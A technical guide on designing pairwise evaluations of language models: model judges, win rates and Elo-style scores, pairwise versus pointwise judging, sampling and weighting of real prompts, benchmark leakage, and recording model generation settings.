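# How to design a pairwise evaluation of language models: judges, prompts, settings and aggregation

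## What a pairwise evaluation measures and when to use one

A pairwise evaluation compares two language models by giving both the same prompt and asking a judge, either a person or another language model, which answer is better. Repeating this over many prompts gives each model a win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. With more than two models, the verdicts can also be used to rank them. Developers use pairwise evaluation for open-ended work, such as drafting a letter or explaining a bug, where no answer key exists and two quite different answers may both be acceptable. The main alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates each answer alone, say from 1 to 10.

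### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a company runs its support assistant on model A and is considering model B. An evaluator sends a real customer question to both models with the same instructions and gets one answer from each. The evaluator then removes the model names, puts the answers in random order and asks the judge which would help the customer more, with "equally good" as a third option. The evaluator repeats this for several hundred questions and counts each tie as half a win for each model. B's win rate might then be 58%.

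That number depends on five choices: the prompts, the configuration of each model, the judge, the collection protocol and the aggregation. A model's configuration is its version, instructions, sampling settings, tools and reasoning effort. The collection protocol covers the order of the answers, the wording of the question put to the judge, the tie option and any repetition. Aggregation is the arithmetic that turns verdicts into a result.

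### From MT-Bench to Arena

Current practice took shape in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and people or a strong model judge the answers. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors typed any prompt, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for one. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had gathered over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models by early 2025. Human votes are slow and costly, so two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used a model as the judge instead and compared every model with one fixed reference model. AlpacaEval's judge makes a binary choice, while Arena-Hard's gives a verdict on a five-point scale. Arena-Hard also uses more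 demanding prompts, which a model-run filter selects from those of real users. Both benchmarks' rankings correlated at around 0.95 with Chatbot Arena's. Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and then Arena. As of November 2026, it runs public leaderboards for language, image and code models, and its home page invites visitors to have a model build a dashboard, a game or a web application.

### What the number estimates

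Model B's win rate against model A estimates the probability that a judge prefers B's answer to A's, for a stated population of judges, a stated population of prompts and stated settings for both models. The result depends partly on chance because the evaluator samples the prompts, the models usually sample their answers, and the judge is one of many who could have been chosen. When ties count as half a win, the win rate estimates the probability that the judge prefers B plus half the probability of a tie.

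Changing any of the stated conditions changes the quantity, even if the models stay the same. Gao and colleagues ranked 18 models with Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.49 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.84 on Arena-Hard's. Replacing the judge with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lowered the correlation on Arena-Hard's prompts to 0.67. Correlations over 18 models are rough, but these gaps are large. A claim such as "B beats A 58% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the prompts, the judges and the settings.

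The same win rate can also describe different situations. A 60% win rate for B may mean that every judge prefers B on the coding prompts, which make up 60% of the set, and A on the rest. It may also mean that six in ten judges prefer B on each prompt. In the first case, the company in the example could send only its coding questions to B. In the second, the judges' tastes differ, and routing questions between the models won't resolve that. Distinguishing the two cases requires a breakdown by prompt type and several judgments of the same pair.

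### Turning scores into win probabilities

Leaderboards usually report one score per model instead of a table of win rates. The usual basis is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a score s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one beats the other:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_A − s_B))

Equivalently, s_B − s_A is the log-odds that B wins. Only differences carry meaning, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Many leaderboards stretch the scores onto the 400-point scale familiar from Elo chess ratings, by multiplying them by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. On that scale the formula becomes:

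P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, so it should win about 91% of the time. The expected win rate falls to 64% for a 100-point lead and about 60% for a 70-point lead. Neighbours on a leaderboard can be only 10 points apart, which gives the higher-ranked model a win rate of about 51.4% and means the lower-ranked one still wins almost 49 comparisons in 100. The formula also predicts results for models that were never compared directly. If B leads A by 70 points and C leads B by 70, C should beat A about 69% of the time. Real preferences may not add up this way.

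### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

Pointwise scores depend on how well the judge uses the scale, and model judges often use it poorly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 model judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts. When a judge rated the same answer ten times, one rating in five, and often more, differed from its most frequent score. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Some judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for the answers that GPT-4 had rejected.

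Judges don't need a shared scale to compare two answers. A severe judge who would score them 4 and 3 can agree with a lenient judge who would score them 9 and 8 that the first is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured this benefit by having four judges compare 12 systems against a fixed GPT-4o-mini baseline on 24 items. Variation from particular judges favouring particular systems fell to about a hundredth of the variation between systems. However, the answer in the first position gained an advantage of 8.6 points, a position bias that pointwise scoring cannot have.

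*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much information coarse scores lose. GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and on 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, its separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. Comparing the same pairs directly reduced ties to 3.9% and raised agreement with the reference labels, counting ties as half right, from 60.5% to 80.6%. About 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which raises both agreement figures. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels did not, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, so the judge could detect differences that its scores did not show.

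Results on code are similar. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a program that passed all its unit tests with one that failed. When the judge QwQ-32B scored each program from 1 to 5, it gave the correct one a higher score in 46% of pairs, a lower score in 7% and the same score in 47%. Splitting those ties evenly would give about 69% accuracy. The same judge reached about 77% when it compared the programs directly and had to choose one. Direct comparison does not make a weak judge reliable, though. Judges without extended reasoning stayed below 60% on the benchmark as a whole, where guessing would give 50%. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that even the best methods struggled to reach 50% accuracy on pairs of generated code, and often gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed.

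The argument against pairwise comparison is that it can magnify superficial differences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on two sets of pairs with human reference labels: 1,131 ordinary judgments from MT-Bench, and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial in which the worse answer looks polished but departs from the instruction. They also tested a hybrid, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and chooses. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

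| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

These judges did better with pairs on ordinary answers but better with separate scores on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% is well below chance, so the polish led it to prefer the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the answer the judge then chose. The MT-Bench comparison puts pointwise scoring at a slight disadvantage because it used whole-number scores, which tie easily. But pairwise comparison also did better on 358 chat pairs without ties,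 where the scores were finer. GPT-4 reached 95.8% with pairwise comparison and 88.6% with pointwise scoring.

PREPAIR improved accuracy on the adversarial pairs by a relative 24.48% on average across six judges, or about 11 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain was among the weaker judges. Asking for separate analyses inside one joint prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo only to 37.6%, so the gain seems to come from analysing each answer in isolation. The method needs an extra model call per answer, although an evaluator can reuse the analyses across comparisons. On MT-Bench, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by two to three points. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the strongest judge in the test, the gap between the formats on the adversarial pairs was already down to 1.9 points.

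*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded the verdicts of four open-weight judges on MT-Bench answers, then had a model rewrite each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of the preferences implied by separate (pointwise) scores. Some of that gap may reflect insensitivity, since a format that produces many ties has fewer preferences to flip. But insensitivity can't explain all of it. In a further test, one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke some of them. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when that answer broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy held steady.

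The gain in resolution and the distraction both seem to arise because a judge that sees two answers together reacts to small differences of any kind. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one speech judge gave louder and quieter versions of a recording the same score on average, but chose the louder one in 59% of direct comparisons. Some differences that a forced choice brings out may not exist. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10, which was not a significant difference overall. It still picked winners when it compared the answers in pairs, and on many of the closest questions the winner changed from one run to the next.

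### Which format suits which task

For ranking whole models with a strong judge, the choice between scoring responses individually and comparing them in pairs matters less than these experiments suggest, because errors on single prompts partly average out. On Arena-Hard's prompts, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average scores correlated with Chatbot Arena's ranking at 0.96, and its pairwise verdicts at 0.94. With Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker judge, the correlation was 0.69 for scores and 0.93 for pairwise verdicts. Pairwise comparison can require many more judgments, however. Scoring 18 models on 500 prompts takes 9,000 judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 153,000. Comparing each model only with a fixed reference opponent avoids most of these judgments, and for most strong judges it did little harm to the ranking.

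Landesberg's results reverse when the task is to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, with separate scores doing better than pairwise comparisons. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-5's separate scores captured 79.8% of the possible gain over a random pick, against 68.6% for a full set of pairwise comparisons, which used about twice as many tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. The tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, so they are only a reason to check whether separate scoring works better.

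Neither pairwise nor pointwise judging has been consistently better for specialist judgments. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight judges on replies to hateful posts and found no significant overall difference between the two formats. Its reference labels came from experts' pointwise scores, which may have biased the test. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparing papers came from where the scores fell on the scale. The advantage disappeared after recalibration, so comparison had not ranked the papers better.

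Pairwise comparison is the natural choice for deciding between two alternatives that differ only slightly. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, adopted it after absolute scores missed subtle changes of emphasis in answers about climate policy. Pointwise scoring is necessary when the decision depends on how good a model is in absolute terms. A hospital cannot tell from a 70% win rate whether either model's advice is fit for patients, since the winner may be the less dangerous of two bad answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback as uses that need absolute judgments. Pointwise scoring works better with narrow criteria. *DevBench* (2026), a code benchmark that chose pointwise scoring to avoid order effects, rated only relevance and helpfulness, and its judge's scores correlated with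 human scores at 0.81.

Published advice conflicts on how to judge correctness. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores, while Jiang and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison, probably because the first group planted differences of tone and the second compared programs with subtle bugs. Comparing models from different developers, whose styles differ, is closer to the first case, and comparing two versions of one model is closer to the second. An evaluator can find out which format works better by running both on about a hundred pairs with reference labels. If the absolute scores tie on pairs where the labels show a clear winner, the scale is too coarse. If the pairwise judge often prefers more assertive or elaborate answers that the labels mark as worse, style is swaying it.

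## Choosing prompts that resemble real use

A win rate is an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts can decide which model comes out ahead. Suppose model B beats model A on 70% of coding prompts and 45% of requests for advice. On a test set with 60% coding prompts and 40% requests for advice, B's overall win rate is 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 45% = 60%. If coding makes up only 15% of the product's real traffic and advice makes up the rest, B's win rate on that traffic is 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 45% = 48.75%. B therefore wins on the test set even though the product's users would slightly prefer A. The two models tie when coding makes up 20% of the traffic.

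People use different products for different tasks. In September 2025 OpenAI released *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of consumer use. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Practical guidance accounted for 29%, and writing and seeking information for 24% each. Anthropic's usage report from the same month put computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, at more than a third of conversations with Claude. A prompt mix that suits one of these products would misrepresent the other.

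### From a target use to a weighted sample

The evaluator first writes down which product, users and period the result should describe, and whether every message or every user counts equally. The last choice matters because a few heavy users can supply most of the messages. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied story requests in WildChat, a public log of 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT models. The 275,635 requests came from 14,404 network addresses, an average of 19 each, but the median address sent only two.

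The evaluator next obtains a record of that use, ideally several weeks of the product's own log, and divides it into strata. A stratum is a group of similar prompts, such as short single-turn coding questions in English. The usual criteria are task, language, length and number of turns. Combining all four quickly produces more groups than a test set can fill (eight tasks, five languages, three lengths and two conversation types make 240), so the evaluator merges the rare groups.

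A language model can sort the prompts, but its mistakes carry over into the weights. The small model that Deshmukh and colleagues used marked 10.8% of the prompts as story requests. A hand check of 100 prompts found no missed stories, but 22% of the prompts marked as story requests were something else, so the true share was probably nearer 8%. Broad categories are also a problem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures based on chat logs and found that the log-based measures tended to assign chats to generic activities that many occupations share.

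Messages can be sorted without anyone reading them. In OpenAI's study, according to a Harvard summary, the researchers saw only the resulting labels. But a pairwise evaluation needs the text for both models to answer, so the evaluator replaces names, contact details and account numbers with invented ones that keep the request intelligible. Prompts about health, money or legal trouble are the hardest to anonymize. If many of them must be removed, the rest should be weighted to match the topic's share of real traffic.

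Logs also contain many near-copies because people resend prompts with small changes. To find them, Deshmukh and colleagues took the first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story request and listed every run of three consecutive tokens. They linked two prompts if at least half of the distinct runs across the pair appeared in both. Three quarters of the requests had at least one near-copy. For 94.2% of the edited prompts, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation, so searching within single conversations would have missed most near-copies. The evaluator can keep one prompt from each group of linked prompts and, if every message should count equally, include the group's size in its weight.

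The evaluator then samples at random within each stratum, taking enough prompts for a separate win rate (a later section covers how many). The overall win rate is

W = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each w is a stratum's share of real traffic and each p is B's win rate in that stratum. The same formula can correct an existing test set with the wrong mix. In the example above, each coding comparison would count 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 times and each advice comparison 0.85 / 0.40 = 2.125 times. The correction costs some precision, because 40% of the comparisons now carry 85% of the weight. It also can't help with a stratum that the test set left out altogether.

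### Who is missing from each source

A product's own log is the closest match to its current use, but it leaves out people who gave up on the product and requests that users have learned not to make. If the current assistant handles spreadsheets badly, its log will contain few spreadsheet questions, and the evaluation will barely test an area where a new model might do better. Logs also become outdated as users' prompts change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in users' prompts were associated with worse performance after deployment.

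Developers without a log of their own can use a public one. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, so anyone with confidential work had reason not to use it. Deshmukh and colleagues classed 43.5% of its story requests as explicit, against 8.5% of the log as a whole. The million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and those in the later Arena releases come mainly from people trying out and comparing models, and some of them may pick prompts to favour a particular model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena's visitors lean towards developers. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. One release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

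ChatGPT's audience is much broader. The Harvard summary reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over the period OpenAI studied. But chatbot logs leave out people who don't use chatbots. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had reached many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers used it.

Curated sets save the work of sampling and allow comparison with published results, but the curators choose the mix of prompts. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, so mathematics counts as much as writing. AlpacaEval has about 800 instructions, mostly from research datasets, and WildBench has about 1,000 difficult tasks from WildChat.

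An evaluator can roughly check how closely a ready-made prompt set resembles real use by comparing its wording or embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) with those of real queries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) did this with two sets of safety prompts and 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The safety prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and less than 0.06 to the real queries. Any set on a single theme would show some of this gap, because real queries also vary widely, so the similarity between two random halves of the query log is a fairer baseline. As the paper acknowledges, a set of attacks may differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers send.

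Synthetic prompts can fill gaps left by other sources. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use them for missing combinations of topic, task and complexity, and for companion prompts in controlled comparisons. They also include expert-written prompts for situations that users rarely raise, and real questions that are barely edited. They argue that a set of polished expert questions would miss failures that messy wording and unclear intent bring out. Synthetic prompts can have the same weakness if a model writes them from scratch. Deshmukh and colleagues instead generated variations on story prompts by imitating real users' edits, such as extending the plot or replacing a character.

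### Work tasks written by experts

Large pieces of professional work rarely appear whole in a chat log, so OpenAI commissioned them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that an expert delivered. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. They take an expert seven hours on average.

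Experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, matched or beat the human expert's work 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. These kinds of task tended to come from different occupations, so the difference may be due to occupation rather than file type. Either way, a different mix of tasks could have changed the order of the models. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the published tasks, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

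GDPval's published set has the same number of tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in that occupation. It excludes manual work and anything that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. Each prompt supplies the full context at once, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models performed worse.

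OpenAI's *LifeVal*, released in November 2026, is a counterpart for life outside work, with tasks such as finding childcare and completing government paperwork. It averages scores instead of comparing answers, but its way of choosing tasks would also suit a pairwise evaluation. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026), explains that OpenAI consulted time-use surveys and then asked 3,995 people where they would most want an assistant's help. A survey can identify needs that people don't yet bring to a chatbot. However, LifeVal weights its 169 tasks equally, regardless of how often they arise. According to a Korean review, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), outsiders cannot reproduce the scores because OpenAI has not published the full task list or the grading method.

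In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling by share of GDP or by occupation. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and they deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. This selection makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but it would not help an insurer choose an assistant.

### Adapting prompts to particular users

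Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% had tested models informally on their own tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. To see whether the prompts could explain such differences, the team had a model rewrite 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks for four invented users, with a neutral rewording as the control.

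In every condition, three model judges compared the answers from each user's point of view. If only one of the two programs passed the tests, that program won outright. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate, in percent, on one of the benchmarks.

| Invented user | vs GPT-4o, original | vs GPT-4o, reworded | vs GPT-4o, adapted | vs GPT-OSS-20B, original | vs GPT-OSS-20B, reworded | vs GPT-OSS-20B, adapted |
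|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9 | 8 | 94 | 3 | 6 | 77 |
| Intermediate | 16 | 19 | 77 | 1 | 2 | 55 |
| Researcher | 63 | 70 | 97 | 8 | 10 | 43 |
| Advanced developer | 88 | 95 | 82 | 91 | 93 | 58 |

On the bare benchmark problems, GPT-5.1 often gave short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor, which suited the invented beginner. Once the prompt described what a beginner needed, GPT-5.1 usually won. The pattern was similar for Gemini 3 Pro against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. For three of the four users, the two models were almost level on the original prompts, but Gemini won at least 90% of comparisons on the adapted ones. Results for two Qwen3 models of different sizes changed much less.

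The size of these shifts is uncertain. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts and also served as one of the judges, although the trends were mostly similar when Qwen3-32B did the rewriting. In a check with six graduate students, people and model judges agreed 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the eight comparisons that used adapted prompts. The rewriting also changed length, context and constraints together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Still, the neutral rewording had little effect, which suggests that the information in a prompt matters more than its phrasing. An evaluator who trims a logged request down to the bare task may therefore remove the details that determine which answer the user would prefer.

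### Difficult prompts and ordinary ones

A faithful sample of real use contains many prompts that both models answer well, and these do little to show which model is better. Benchmark designers therefore look for prompts that separate models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how they selected the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English.
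2. They computed an embedding of each prompt and used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, which left just over 500 topics.
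5. They chose 250 of those topics at random and took two prompts from each.

Scoring the prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama 3 70B. On a sample of 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time. This agreement between models does not show that people would recognise the same qualities in the prompts.

Li and colleagues measured separation as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For 20 leading models of early 2024, it was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard's larger number of prompts explains part of its lead over MT-Bench. In a fairer test, they applied the same filter to WildChat and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of pairs, and their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.92 with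 Chatbot Arena's. The random prompts separated 75.6%, but the correlation was only 0.46, so they often separated models confidently in a different order from Arena's voters. Perhaps the judge was reacting to style when the prompts were easy. The filter may also have moved WildChat's mix of prompts closer to Arena's technical one, which would raise the correlation without making the test more relevant to other users.

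The filter changes the mix of topics a great deal. A prompt has to show at least six of the seven qualities, and prompts about game development or mathematical proofs do so far more often than those in "Flirty Texting Strategies". Only about one topic in eight survives. Each chosen topic then contributes two prompts, regardless of how popular it was. The 500 prompts are all in English, although prompts in other languages made up 43.5% of Arena's traffic by January 2025. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may favour technical subjects. A model's win rate on Arena-Hard therefore predicts its win rate with the public poorly, even when the two rank models in the same order.

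An evaluator can get some of both benefits by treating difficulty as another stratum. Suppose difficult prompts make up 10% of real traffic. The evaluator can make them half of the test set, which gives a precise result where the models differ most, and then weight them back to 10% in the overall score. If B wins 65% of the difficult prompts and half of the others, its overall win rate is 51.5%. This small gap means that most requests would give users no reason to prefer either model. If failures on difficult prompts are serious, the win rate on those prompts is also worth reporting separately.

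### Prompts that leak into training

Test prompts lose value once developers can train on them or on others like them. Sending a prompt to a hosted model gives the model's provider a copy. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

Many of Arena's prompts repeat, so it may be easier to train for than its stream of new prompts suggests. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to the developer Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

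To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, the same team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. All three versions trained for 1,300 steps with the same settings. GPT-4o then compared their answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate was 23.5% for the version with no Arena data, 42.7% for the version with 30% and 49.9% for the version with 70%.

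Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. MMLU is a poor measure of conversational ability, however, and training on real users' requests may make a model more helpful in general. A pairwise test on prompts from a different group of users would distinguish the two explanations better. Either way, the experiment shows that a developer with access to prompts from the same source can raise its win rate sharply, even without much tuning.

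Keeping the prompts private reduces the risk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but not their test sets. They aim to keep 65% of the prompts fixed from one evaluation to the next and refresh the rest as the subject changes. Keeping those prompts fixed makes results comparable over time. The researchers lock them before each run so nobody can adjust them in response to the scores.

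The refreshed part reflects changes in use, which can be fast. Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The weights need updating too. If coding rose from 15% to 25% of traffic in the example at the start of this section, B's win rate would rise from 48.75% to 51.25% even if neither model changed.

Using both parts also helps detect leakage. The evaluator compares a newer model with one that predates the core, on both the core and the fresh prompts, using the same strata and weights. If the newer model's lead is clearly larger on the core, that model has probably trained on the core or on something close to it.

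## Fixing the models and their generation settings

A model can answer differently under the same name if its developer updates it, a provider serves a cheaper version, or the user gives it more time to reason. A pairwise evaluation therefore compares two configurations, and the evaluator should record both before collecting any answers and keep them fixed throughout.

| Item | What to record | How it can change the winner |
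|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated release or, for open weights, the exact file | A developer can put a new model behind an old name |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | It sets tone, length and format, and one model may follow it better |
| Temperature | The value, or "provider's default" | Higher values give more varied answers and more slips |
| Output limit | The maximum number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts | It cuts off the model that writes or reasons more |
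| Reasoning effort | The level or token budget | More reasoning can correct mistakes on difficult prompts |
| Tools | Search, code execution, files and the software that connects them | A model without search has to guess about recent events |
| Serving provider | The company and the endpoint | Providers choose their own software, defaults and filters |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights | Coarser rounding saves memory but can make answers worse |
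| Date | The first and last day of the run | Hosted models and search results change over time |

### One model, several leaderboard entries

Arena now lists many of these choices as separate entries. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at high and max effort in July 2026. GPT-5.4 has entries at high and medium effort in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results to it. Seedream 4, an image model from ByteDance, had one entry for ByteDance's endpoint and others for the hosting company fal.ai. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron entries include the name of a 4-bit number format, NVFP4.

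These entries give a rough measure of how much effort affects a model's score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Arena's scores for the week ending 6 September 2026, includes five pairs of entries, each pair for a single model. The last column converts each score gap into the first entry's expected win rate against the second.

| Leaderboard | Model | First entry | Second entry | Gap | Expected win rate |
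|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | high, 1505 ± 4 | no label, 1498 ± 3 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Text, overall | Claude Opus 4.7 | high, 1502 ± 4 | no label, 1494 ± 4 | 8 | 51.2% |
| Text, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | high, 1552 ± 6 | no label, 1546 ± 5 | 6 | 50.9% |
| Text, coding | Claude Opus 4.7 | high, 1552 ± 6 | no label, 1547 ± 6 | 5 | 50.7% |
| Front-end development | Claude Opus 5 | max, 1688 ± 8 | high, 1661 ± 7 | 27 | 53.9% |

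The two overall gaps are only just larger than their uncertainty, and the two coding gaps are smaller. The front-end gap is much clearer. Three models from Alibaba and Moonshot ranked between the two Opus 5 entries, although the closest was only two points behind the max setting. Building a web page may leave more room for planning and checking than most chat questions. But the rows also differ in model and in the settings compared, so they don't isolate the effect of the task.

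A model's name alone may not identify the version tested. In March 2026 Arena moved an older version of xAI's image model Grok Imagine to a dated name and gave the plain name to the latest version. Anyone who had recorded only the plain name in February would find a different version under it a month later. Scores can also depend on the dates of the votes counted. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena did not give a reason in its changelog.

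### Why the same settings give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a number z, and the temperature T controls how closely the random choice follows those numbers:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

If there are only two possible tokens and their z values differ by 1, the token with the higher z value has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always chooses the token with the highest z value, which should make the answer repeatable.

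A hosted model may still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digits can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Answers from two providers serving the same open-weight model can differ for more serious reasons, such as lower numerical precision or a faulty chat template (the markup that separates the user's text from the model's).

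The size of these effects depends on the model, the provider and the prompts. The evaluator should measure it by comparing the model with itself, using two runs with supposedly identical settings or one run on each of two providers. The evaluator counts how many answers match word for word and has the judge compare the rest. Over 200 prompts, the win rate of one run against the other should fall within about 7 points of 50%. If one provider's copy wins 60% of the time, the evaluator should look for a fault before comparing that model with any other.

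When sampling is random, there is also a case for drawing several answers to each prompt. Suppose B's answer would beat A's in 70% of draws on a particular prompt. A single draw then shows B losing 30% of the time. If the evaluator draws K independent answers from each model, judges them in K pairs and averages the verdicts, the variance of the win rate over N prompts is

(V_prompts + V_draws / K) / N

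V_prompts measures how much B's chance of winning varies from prompt to prompt, and V_draws is the average variance of a single verdict on a given prompt. With 200 prompts, an overall win rate of 55%, and a chance of winning that has a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points with one draw per prompt and 2.2 points with five. Using 1,000 prompts with one draw each would lower it to 1.6 points and require the same number of answers and verdicts as five draws on each of 200 prompts, so adding new prompts is better than repeating draws when new prompts are available.

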